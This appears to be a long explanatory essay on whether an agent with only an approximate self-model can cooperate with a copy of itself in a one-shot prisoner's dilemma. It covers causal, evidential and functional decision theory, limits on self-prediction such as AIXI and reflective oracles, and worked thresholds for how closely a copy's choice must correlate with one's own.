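# Can an agent with only an approximate model of itself cooperate with a copy of itself?

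## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with the game at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, are usually credited with discovering it. Albert Tucker supplied the story of the prisoners, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. If both confess, both serve time, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Staying silent is the cooperative move, and confessing is defection.

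Robert Nozick described a prisoner's dilemma between twins in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about what a rational player should do in it. No agent has a perfect model of itself, so an agent playing against its copy cannot work out in full detail what the copy will do. It is unclear whether this rules out cooperation between them.

### The standard payoffs

This section uses the following payoffs as standard, with the player's own payoff first and the other player's second. Higher numbers are better, and they include everything a player cares about.

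| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better against every move the other can make. To follow this argument, a player needs to know only their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and doesn't need to predict what the other will do.

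Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

All of this concerns the one-shot game, in which the players play once and cannot communicate or make binding promises. A repeated game gives players an ordinary reason to cooperate that the one-shot game lacks, since defecting in one round may bring retaliation in a later one.

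### Copies, replicas and superrational players

Here, a copy is another agent that runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs. A near-copy differs slightly in its procedure or its inputs. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy is called a twin prisoner's dilemma. If the procedure is deterministic, both players make the same choice, so they get either 2 each or 1 each, and the other two outcomes in the table cannot occur.

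People do not meet exact copies of themselves, but Conitzer and Oesterheld observe in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that copying is normal for software. Two people might each send a copy of the same program to act for them. Two programs might also be near-copies, for example if the same learning algorithm produced both from similar data.

The copy also doesn't need to share the agent's whole mind. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares separates a person's decision algorithm from the rest of the person. Two people might reason the same way about a simple game and still draw entirely different pictures, but Soares argues that only their shared reasoning matters for the game.

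*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take both a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if, and only if, it predicted that the player would leave the thousand. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner may take or leave $1,000, and receives $1,000,000 if, and only if, the other leaves the thousand. One way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and see what it does. The other prisoner is already such a replica, though perhaps a poor one, and so can stand in for the predictor.

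Lewis allowed that a replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and that even a poor replica might have some predictive power. He still rejected cooperation, because neither prisoner's choice affects whether the other betrays him, however alike they are and however certain they are of deciding alike. Each is therefore a thousand dollars better off taking the thousand.

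Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, came to the opposite conclusion. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, it settles it the same way for every rational player, so they all cooperate or all defect. Each player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational and take into account that the others are superrational. The definition is deliberately circular so that a player can take in the whole chain of "she knows that I know" in one step.

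The conclusion still holds if the players can randomise. Suppose each cooperates independently with the same probability p. With the standard payoffs, each player's expected payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which simplifies to 1 + p. This is highest at p = 1, when both players are certain to cooperate.

Hofstadter's argument applies to ideal reasoners who know one another to be ideal reasoners, but when Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play by letter, fourteen defected. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* requires only that the opponent be "sufficiently similar". How similar the opponent must be is then a quantitative question.

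### What three decision theories advise

Lewis and Hofstadter agreed about the facts of the case but disagreed about what makes a choice good. Decision theorists have turned their two views into explicit rules.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a player chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. Let q be the player's probability that the other will cooperate. Neither player can affect the other, so q is the same for both acts. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, which is 1 more at every value of q. Even a perfect model of the copy would not give a CDT player a reason to cooperate, because it would only change q.

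Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a player treats their own choice as evidence about the outcome and chooses the act with the highest expected payoff given that evidence. Against a copy, cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy also cooperates, which gives a payoff of 2, while defecting is equally strong evidence that the copy defects, which gives a payoff of 1. The player therefore cooperates, without assuming that either choice causes the other.

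*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third rule. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run. The copy runs the same procedure, so both get 2 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect". The agent therefore cooperates.

EDT and FDT agree here but disagree about other correlations. In an imaginary world where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless, a follower of EDT (at least in its simplest form) gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of a higher cancer risk. A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which also favours FDT, criticises EDT for giving weight to spurious correlations and CDT for dismissing as spurious some that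 matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare two copies of an agent to two working calculators. Anyone who sees one calculator add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum. A fault in either calculator would weaken that inference without destroying it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of inferences from an imperfect model of an agent.

CDT and its rivals disagree mainly about which outcomes a player should treat as possible. A CDT player holds the copy's move fixed while considering each of its own acts, and so compares all four cells of the table. Soares replies that "I defect and my twin cooperates" is not a real possibility, and that mutual cooperation is plainly the better of the two outcomes left. Leslie (1991) similarly described a person acting in step with an exact double as "quasi-causing" what the double does. Leslie thought this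 was not true causation but was just as good for getting things done. Lewis would answer that the other's move does not depend on one's own, whatever one calls the connection. The dispute remains open, but the quality of the self-model makes no difference to a committed CDT player, so the question about approximate models only arises for agents that give some weight to the connection between their move and the copy's.

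### What it means to have a model of oneself

A self-model is the part of an agent's world model that predicts the agent's own actions. It need not describe the agent's inner workings, and an agent can learn one from experience, much as it learns about anything else.

The online discussion *World-models containing self-models* gives the simple case of a program that learns a task by trial and error over many episodes. The program builds a model that predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation and an action, then plans by searching through possible sequences of actions. Suppose one action brings a fairly large reward but forces the program to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The program learns where that action leads, and it learns what happens when it does nothing. But it never learns that the action forces it to do nothing, because its planning treats every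 future action as a free choice, so it keeps choosing that action.

The proposed remedy is a second model that predicts the next situation from the present one alone. To do this well, it has to capture, at least implicitly, what the program will do. The program can then use the first model to predict the immediate effect of an action and the second to predict everything after. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-prediction" for predicting one's own actions along with one's observations.

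A self-model can be approximate in several ways, with different consequences. It may be wrong about some situations. For example, an agent that has only played repeated games might predict its own moves in them without error but mispredict what it would do in a one-shot game.

An agent's model of itself may also be coarser than the real computation. The model "I cooperate when the game is symmetrical" leaves out nearly everything that happens when the agent decides, but it may still give the right answer. Some coarseness is unavoidable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it.

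Finally, the model may be uncertain, giving probabilities for the agent's actions instead of a single answer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical ideal learner, that models its own actions and observations together. Uncertainty about oneself can be useful, because a follower of EDT has to work out what to expect given that it cooperates. If it is certain that it will defect, the probability of cooperating is zero, and the calculation requires dividing zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a basic problem for agents that know their own behaviour too well.

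### The argument and the reply

The case against cooperation can now be put as a short argument:

1. An agent cannot model its copy's exact computation.
2. Cooperating with the copy requires such a model.
3. Therefore the agent cannot cooperate with its copy.

The argument for the first premise is that the copy is as large and complicated as the agent, so a complete model of it would have to fit inside the agent and leave room for everything else the agent does. The second premise is appealing because cooperating with a defector has a payoff of 0. A cautious player therefore wants assurance about the other's move, and the obvious way to get it is to work out what the other will do. The copy is trying to work out the same thing about the player.

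The usual reply is that people cooperate even though nobody can compute another person's exact train of thought, or even their own in advance. This reply denies the second premise without disputing the first. Soares goes further and holds that people share the decision-making part of their minds with others, and that this is enough for them to cooperate.

The reply is incomplete, because people may cooperate for reasons that have nothing to do with modelling one another. Some of Hofstadter's friends did: the philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred being cheated to cheating, Charles Brenner did not want to appear in print as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Hofstadter counted the first two as cooperating for the wrong reasons. Such cases show that people can cooperate without exact models of one another, but not that approximate models led them to do so.

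The second premise also conflates knowing what the other player will do with knowing that the other player reasons as I do. The schoolgirl with her division problem knows the second before the first. She may guess 49 or 39, but she is sure that the boy in the other county will write down whatever answer she correctly works out.

Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's friends, is an example of the reverse case. Buresh noticed an inclination to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that everyone else was much the same, and forecast six or seven cooperators among the twenty players. There were six, so the rough self-model predicted other people very well. But Buresh used the forecast as a fixed fact about the others, and defected because defecting pays more against any fixed forecast. A player who has no forecast but is sure that the other will choose alike compares 2 for mutual cooperation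 with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates under EDT or FDT.

The schoolgirl can therefore be wrong about the answer but right that the two answers will match, as she is when she guesses 49. If the boy has been dividing a different number, she is wrong about the match, however good her arithmetic.

The two kinds of error can also increase each other. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who held back get nothing. The game is not a prisoner's dilemma, since holding back together pays more than pushing. A player who notices a slight hesitation in herself, and believes the others think as she does, must suppose that they are all hesitating too. Somebody will probably push, so she had better push as well. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt".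 Because she believes the others reason as she does, her small uncertainty about herself becomes a large uncertainty about everyone.

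## Why an agent cannot contain an exact model of itself

An agent can have a complete description of itself. A program can obtain its own source code through quining, a standard programming technique, and Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) note in *Reflective Oracles* that two programs can obtain each other's code in the same way. Working out what the code will do is harder, and an agent might have its copy's full source code and still be unable to compute the copy's move.

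### A simulator that has to simulate itself

The obvious way for an agent to predict its copy is to run the copy's program. Suppose both players in the twin prisoner's dilemma follow the rule "simulate the other player, then make the best reply". The agent simulates the copy, the simulated copy simulates the agent, and so on. Each simulation has to wait for the one inside it, so none of them finishes and neither player ever moves.

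*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley will think Vizzini thinks, and so on without end.

The regress only affects players who predict each other. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who pointed out that a universal Turing machine (a program that can run any other program) can predict an opposing machine perfectly from that machine's design, but cannot predict its opponents perfectly and play against them at the same time. A spectator can predict a player perfectly as long as the player's program eventually stops.

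More computing power does not help either, because a copy has the same power as the original. For example, a halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish. A machine with one could predict ordinary programs, but it could not in general predict another machine with the same oracle.

The same regress comes up when researchers train several learning agents together. Some training methods let an agent account for how the other agents are learning. Meulemans and colleagues observe that these methods often assume the other agents don't do this themselves. That assumption stops the regress, but it is false when the other agent is a copy.

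### Limits of size and time

An agent cannot hold a complete model of itself alongside everything else it has to think about, but a short description may still fit. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the world's exact laws and starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. They call uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes "logical uncertainty".

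Time is a stricter limit. In the discussion under *World-models containing self-models*, a commenter considers an agent that tries every hypothesis l bits long and runs each for t steps. There are about 2^l such hypotheses, so the agent needs about 2^l × t steps. If l is 20 and t is 1,000, the agent runs about a million hypotheses and takes about a billion steps. A hypothesis that contained the agent would have to reproduce those billion steps within its own limit of a thousand. Raising t would not help, because the agent's running time would grow in proportion.

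The post's author accepted that this was a real problem, but thought a bounded system could still adopt a hypothesis containing a model of itself, at any level of precision, given enough evidence. To evaluate such a hypothesis, the system would need a way to reason about computations too long to run. Both sides agreed that the underlying problem was logical uncertainty.

The time limit rules out repeating the whole computation, but there may be a shortcut to the result. For example, we can tell without running it that a program that adds up a million even numbers will print an even number. An agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma only has to predict whether its copy cooperates, and that might be just as easy.

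### Doing the opposite of the prediction

Even a predictor with unlimited time would fail to predict some players. Suppose a program P takes any player's source code and correctly reports what that player will do. A programmer could then write a player D that runs P on D's own code and does the opposite of what P reports. P is wrong about D, so no program can correctly predict every player. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

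Demski and Garrabrant compare the situation to mapping a road that is still being built by people who will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. The map can be accurate only if the builders do not see it. Similarly, a predictor may be right about a contrary agent as long as it hides its prediction from the agent.

Self-interest can give an agent a reason to act contrary to a prediction about it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player plans to show heads and the second predicts this, the second shows tails. But if the first player predicts that, it shows tails too. The players cannot both predict each other perfectly if they both choose deterministically.

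Designers may also have a reason to make an agent contrary, because an agent that never tries an action may never learn its consequences. Demski and Garrabrant describe a remedy in which the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it is about to do. Such an agent cannot have an exact model of itself, because it would do something other than what the model predicts.

The prisoner's dilemma gives players no reason of this kind to be contrary, since defecting is the better reply to either move. The diagonal argument also does not apply to an agent that does whatever it predicts it will do. For that agent, "I will cooperate" and "I will defect" are both accurate predictions, because the agent would act on whichever one it made. It therefore has two accurate self-models, and accuracy gives it no reason to prefer the one that leads to cooperation.

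### AIXI and AIXItl

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that could be producing those observations and rewards in response to its actions. It discards the programs that contradict what has happened so far and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then plans ahead by averaging over what it might observe, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step.

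All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, because no program can determine which programs will ever produce an output. So AIXI cannot appear in any of the environments it considers. If one AIXI met another, the true description of its environment would not be among its hypotheses.

AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per move. Going through them all takes on the order of 2^l × t steps per move, which is far more than t, so AIXItl exceeds its own time limit and is not one of the programs it considers.

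In 2014, critics and defenders of AIXI argued online about how much this matters. One critic described a game in which a robot running AIXItl plays against an opponent that can measure its temperature. The robot can cooperate with the opponent or exploit it, but working out how to exploit it takes a long calculation that heats the robot up. If both cooperate, they get 2 each. If the robot exploits a cooperator, it gets 3 and the opponent gets 0. If the opponent defects, they get 1 each. A wary opponent defects whenever the robot heats up. AIXItl works through a vast number of programs at every step and cannot choose to stop, so it always heats up and gets 1.

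A commenter replied that AIXI can still learn models arbitrarily close to itself. Its hypotheses include programs that simulate a physical agent whose behaviour is almost exactly AIXI's. If AIXI were running on a machine in its world, its observations would favour those programs, and it would learn an almost exact model of itself. The commenter added that if people could learn facts about the world that AIXI's method of learning could not, human learning would seem to be uncomputable.

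Others gave two answers. The first was that a longer series of observations requires a closer approximation, which takes a longer program, and AIXI gives long programs very little weight. The second was that AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing its actions freely, whatever happens to the machine it runs on. The commenter came to accept a version of the second answer, in which AIXI queries its model one step at a time and supplies the action itself, so even a faithful simulation of the machine never determines what the machine does next. After rereading an introduction to AIXI, though, the commenter was unsure again.

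Another commenter objected that humans would do badly at such games too, since nobody can will their brain to stop giving off heat. The critic answered that it still matters whether an ideal agent could succeed, even if humans would fail.

The commenter's first point seems right about prediction, since AIXI's hypotheses include close approximations to AIXI. But an agent can have an excellent model of the machine it runs on and still fail to use that model when it plans, and making the model more accurate would not fix that.

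Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct fix, which is to let each hypothesis generate the agent's actions as well as its observations. Their agent, joint AIXI, is still uncomputable, so its real actions come from a process outside its hypotheses. They therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They proved that some infinite sequences of actions prevent the agent from learning even the simplest environment, where each reward equals the action (0 or 1) the agent just took.

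This failure is less serious than it sounds, because joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence. It can also be partly fixed. The agent's probabilities for the next step can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. An agent can therefore learn how such an environment responds to it without having an exact model of its own choices. The result does not extend to an environment that contains a second joint AIXI, because that environment is not computable.

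### The grain-of-truth problem

An agent's prior (its starting probabilities) has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the world the agent is actually in, including the other agents there. Without a grain of truth, learning can go wrong. For example, Demski and Garrabrant mention that the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, or its probabilities may not match how often things happen.

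The agent's predictions can still be useful. If it gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1/1,024, its total prediction error will never exceed that hypothesis's error by more than 10 bits. So an agent with a good approximation among its hypotheses will predict almost as well as that approximation, even if none of its hypotheses is true.

With ordinary environments, one can usually assume a grain of truth. With other agents this may be impossible, because what they do depends on what they believe. For example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a trigger policy cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Suppose each player is certain that the other will follow the trigger policy that defects from round 10. With the standard payoffs in every round, the best reply is to defect from round 9, which earns 3 from a cooperator just before cooperation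 would have ended anyway. Both players therefore defect in round 9, and each sees the other do something it was certain would not happen.

Suppose we now add the other player's actual policy, "defect from round 9", to each player's hypotheses with weight w, leaving 1 − w for the old one. Over rounds 8 to 10, each player then expects a total of 6 − 2w from starting to defect in round 9, and 5 from starting in round 8. If w is more than a half, the addition makes both players switch to defecting from round 8, so once again neither player's hypotheses include what the other will do.

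Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if both players start with the set of all trigger policies as their hypotheses, including the one that never defects first, the best reply is always in that set, however the players weight their hypotheses. The two players end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever from some round onwards. But the best reply falls outside the set again if, for example, we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move.

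In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked for a reasonably large set of policies that contains the best replies to its own members, and they used trigger policies as an example. Finding such a set took 22 years. In the meantime, other theorists proved that several conditions one might want it to meet could not all hold.

### Reflective oracles

Giving the agent a more powerful class of hypotheses does not solve the problem if those hypotheses use an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. Kusum (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. The best predictor for the hypotheses that use such an oracle is too hard to compute with that oracle. A stronger oracle can compute it, but that oracle also allows new hypotheses, and it cannot compute the best predictor for those.

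A reflective oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. It takes questions of the form "does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

For example, suppose the contrary player D asks the oracle whether D will cooperate with probability greater than 1/2, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability r, D cooperates with probability 1 − r. If r were 0.3, D would cooperate with probability 0.7, so the oracle would have to say yes every time, which contradicts r = 0.3. Every other value of r except 1/2 also leads to a contradiction. At r = 1/2, D cooperates exactly half the time and the oracle may answer at random, so its answers are consistent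 with D's behaviour. This consistent value is called a fixed point. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that answers all questions of this kind consistently.

This solves the grain-of-truth problem. Leike and colleagues showed that the set of policies a machine can compute with a given reflective oracle includes every computable policy, along with the best replies of players who are uncertain which policies in the set the others are following. A player can therefore give positive probability to a world that contains other players just like itself. Wyeth and colleagues completed and extended this solution, covering the case that Kalai and Lehrer originally asked about. A well-known impossibility theorem by John Nachbar does not apply here because some policies in the set randomise in a way that no deterministic policy in the set can match.

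Reflective oracles also help with the pattern that defeats joint AIXI. Kusum proved that a predictor with such an oracle can learn a rule that covers only part of its data. For example, it can learn that every second bit repeats the bit before it, even if the remaining bits follow no computable rule.

No computable agent can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Contrary machines fail to make the oracle wrong only because they can query it but cannot inspect the probabilities behind its answers. If the oracle were computable, a machine could calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to the question about that machine, closely enough to tell 0 from 1, and then do the opposite without using randomness. The machine would output 1 either always or never, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

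Agents can still approximate the oracle. Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that answers more questions, and more precisely, the longer it runs, and revises earlier answers when they become inconsistent. Its answers converge on those of a reflective oracle, but there is no general way to know how close they are. It is also unclear what the equivalent would be for agents with limited computing power. The commenter on *World-models containing self-models* pointed out that an agent with a reflective oracle can look up the choice probabilities of a smarter agent, which real agents cannot do.

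All the players must also share one oracle, since different oracles can give different answers to the same question. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for people who share a culture. It is easier to accept for copies, which would share an oracle if they had one.

### Perfect prediction and mutual defection

Suppose two copies had a reflective oracle and could therefore predict each other without error. Fallenstein and colleagues describe agents of this kind that follow CDT, so each holds the copy's move fixed while comparing its own acts. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected payoffs of an agent's two possible acts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is above one half exactly when the first act is better, so the agent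 can use the oracle's answer to choose its act.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, we can treat defection as the first act and divide the standard payoffs by 3 to fit the scale. Whatever the copy does, defecting is then worth 1/3 more than cooperating. The machine therefore outputs 1 with probability 2/3, and the oracle's answer leads both players to defect. Each player predicts the other perfectly, but each gets a payoff of 1 before scaling, while mutual cooperation would give each 2.

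Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents like these play a Nash equilibrium in any one-shot game of this form, which in the one-shot dilemma means mutual defection. Wyeth and colleagues proved a related result for players who don't know each other's policies at first but learn them during an infinitely repeated game. If these players share a reflective oracle and treat one another's choices as independent, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In a repeated dilemma this can mean lasting cooperation, as it does with the trigger policies, because each player fears retaliation.

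Accurate modelling is therefore not enough for cooperation. These two agents treat the copy's move as fixed, but agents that predict their own actions jointly with the rest of the world don't have to.

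## How closely the copy's choice must track one's own

An EDT player's own move is conclusive evidence about what an exact copy will do. It is weaker evidence about a near-copy, so the player has to work out whether it is still strong enough to justify cooperating.

### The condition for cooperating

Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the player cooperates, and b the probability that the other cooperates given that the player defects. The choice correlation, Δ, is a − b. With the standard payoffs, the expected payoff is 2a for cooperating and 3b + (1 − b), or 1 + 2b, for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when 2a > 1 + 2b, which is equivalent to Δ > 1/2.

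The rule is this simple because, with the standard payoffs, the other player's cooperation always adds 2 to a player's payoff and the player's own defection always adds 1. A player who cooperates therefore gives up 1 for certain and gains 2Δ in expectation.

With these payoffs, an EDT player's choice depends on how closely the other player's move is tied to its own, not on how often the other cooperates overall. If a is 0.55 and b is 0, cooperating is worth 1.1 and defecting is worth 1, so the player should cooperate even though the other may well defect. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting is worth 2, so the player should defect even though the other would almost certainly cooperate if it did.

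With other payoffs of this kind, Δ must exceed what a player loses by cooperating divided by what it gains from the other's cooperation. Suppose two strangers play a game in which cooperating gives a player a 1% risk of dying and defecting gives the other player a 2% risk. The loss is again half the gain, so Δ must again exceed 1/2, or somewhat less if the players care about each other's survival. If the strangers come from different civilisations, Δ is very hard to estimate and may be close to zero.

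Lewis stated the condition in terms of how reliably one prisoner's choice predicts the other's. He averaged the probability that the two choose alike given that one cooperates and the probability that they choose alike given that one defects. According to Lewis, this average, which equals (1 + Δ)/2, must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the cost divided by the benefit. In Lewis's game r is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, so an average just above 0.5005 is enough, and even a very poor replica creates a conflict between the decision theories. With the standard payoffs r is 1/2, so the average must exceed 0.75. Lewis noted that if r is high enough, or if both players tend to choose at random, every theory recommends defecting.

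*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) shows that, with Lewis's payoffs, even a weak correlation between the two choices can be enough for cooperation. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. At the last minute, each can change it to a payment of $1,000 to herself. Alice doesn't know what fraction of people like them would leave the payment alone, so she treats her own choice as one more observation. If what she already knows is worth n past cases, half of them cooperators, Δ is 1/(n + 1). If Alice follows EDT, she cooperates as long as n is below about 1,000.

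The same calculation gives a very different answer with the standard payoffs, because 1/(n + 1) exceeds 1/2 only if n is less than 1. If Alice considers every fraction of cooperators equally likely, that is equivalent to having seen two past cases, so her Δ is 1/3 and she should defect. Before cooperating, even a player who knows almost nothing about the population therefore needs some reason beyond shared membership in it to think that the two players will decide alike.

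### Partial copies, slips and other payoffs

Suppose the other player decides in exactly the same way as the player with probability s, and otherwise acts independently, cooperating with probability k. Then a is s + (1 − s)k and b is (1 − s)k, so Δ = s. The player should cooperate if s is more than 50%. It doesn't need to know k, which it would have to forecast for an unrelated opponent. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* for players who receive a similarity score.

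The probability s differs from the proportion of games in which the players make the same choice, because independent players often agree by chance. If the other player matches one's choice with probability m, whichever choice one makes, Δ is 2m − 1, which exceeds 1/2 only if m is above 3/4. A 70% chance that the other player makes the same choice is therefore too low for cooperation, although a 70% chance that it shares one's reasoning is enough.

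Now suppose that both players always reach the same decision, but the copy mistakenly does the opposite with probability e. The copy then cooperates with probability 1 − e if the player decides to cooperate, and with probability e if the player decides to defect. Δ is therefore 1 − 2e, and the player should cooperate if e is below 1/4.

This assumes that the player always does what it decides to do. If it is as likely as the copy to do the opposite, its decision changes its own chance of cooperating by only 1 − 2e. The expected loss from deciding to cooperate then shrinks along with the expected gain, and the decision is worthwhile whenever e is below 1/2.

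Mistakes in reasoning lower Δ more than mistakes in carrying out a decision. Suppose there is a correct answer to what players like these should do, each player independently reaches it with probability 1 − e, and beforehand each considers both answers equally likely to be correct. When a player concludes "cooperate", it or its copy may have made a mistake, so Δ is (1 − 2e)², which exceeds 1/2 only if e is below about 0.15.

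Many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma use different payoffs: 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting then gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the player's best choice can depend on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the other reasons as the player does, and so makes the same choice, with probability s, and otherwise cooperates with probability k. Cooperating is then better when s is greater than (1 + k)/(3 + k). This threshold is 1/3 if an independent player never cooperates, 3/7 if it cooperates half the time, and 1/2 if it always does. A player who is more than 50% sure that the other shares its reasoning can therefore cooperate without forecasting what an independent player would do.

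### Shared errors and independent errors

Two copies that misjudge a game because of a fault in their common procedure misjudge it in the same way, so Δ is still 1. Similarly, Lewis noted that two prisoners may be alike because they are "given to the same sorts of irrationality".

Independent errors lower Δ, even if each player's reasoning is no less accurate. Suppose two programs can't compute which choice is better, so each estimates the answer from random samples and is right 80% of the time. If they use the same random numbers, they make the same mistakes, so Δ is 1 and they should cooperate. If each draws its own random numbers, they are only near-copies. Assuming both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, Δ is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36, and they should defect.

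Most differences between near-copies cause neither kind of error. Oesterheld imagines players who differ in a childhood memory or in basketball skill, or who receive the rules of the game in different fonts. They will very probably still make the same choice, because these differences don't affect how they reason about the game.

Errors that both copies share can still lower their payoffs. If both misread the payoffs and conclude that defection is best, they get 1 each instead of 2. The same happens if both wrongly estimate that Δ is 0.3. But some shared errors are harmless. Suppose both copies have a self-model that gives a 90% chance of defecting when they are about to cooperate. With the standard payoffs, an EDT player compares its expected payoff given each act, and that comparison doesn't depend on how likely it thinks each act is. The wrong forecast therefore does no harm between exact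 copies, as long as the self-model doesn't rule out either act.

A player may also be wrong about whether the other is a copy. If it cooperates because it mistakes an independent player for a copy, it gets 1 less than it would have by defecting, whatever the other player does. If it defects because it mistakes a copy for an independent player, it also gets 1 less, since both end up with 1 instead of 2. Because the two losses are equal, the player should cooperate only if it is more than 50% sure that the other is a copy.

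Doubts about who the other player is and how reliable it is multiply. If the player is 70% sure that it faces a copy, and copies slip 15% of the time, Δ is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Either doubt alone would leave Δ at 0.7, well above the threshold, but together they lower it just enough to make the player defect.

### Whether small differences destroy the match

Even if an agent has, in some logical sense, full control over an exact copy's choice, that control need not fall off sharply as the other player becomes less like it. In the first worked case, Δ fell only in step with the probability that the two players settle the matter in the same way. EDT's recommendation changes abruptly only when Δ crosses 1/2, and near that point the two acts have almost the same expected payoff.

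A sharp decline is more plausible when the reasoning is long. Suppose two near-copies have a 1% chance of diverging at each step, and choose independently once they diverge. The chance that they have not diverged is about 90% after 10 steps. After 69 steps it is just under 50%, and they should defect. So near-copies can more easily rely on one another if they decide by a short argument than if they draw on everything they know.

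Partial similarity between two programs is also hard to define. Someone in an online discussion asked for a measure of similarity under which a tiny difference between two algorithms would only slightly change their reasons for cooperating. Treutlein replied that two fully specified algorithms in fully specified situations are either logically identical or not. On this view, the correlation varies smoothly only because an agent is uncertain about the other's algorithm and situation. Treutlein worried that a full theory along these lines might imply that humans never correlate with anything.

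This worry is less serious for EDT than it first appears, because Δ only has to describe a player's uncertainty in the twin prisoner's dilemma about the other player's algorithm and, usually, about what its own algorithm will output. The worry is serious for a theory that requires the two algorithms to be the same, as some versions of FDT do.

### Matching without shared reasoning

A long record of identical choices is weak evidence about Δ if the player has always made the same choice. For example, a player who has always cooperated will have matched every choice of a program that cooperates with everyone. The program would also have cooperated if the player had defected, so a and b are both 1 and Δ is 0. The player gets 2 by cooperating and could have had 3 by defecting.

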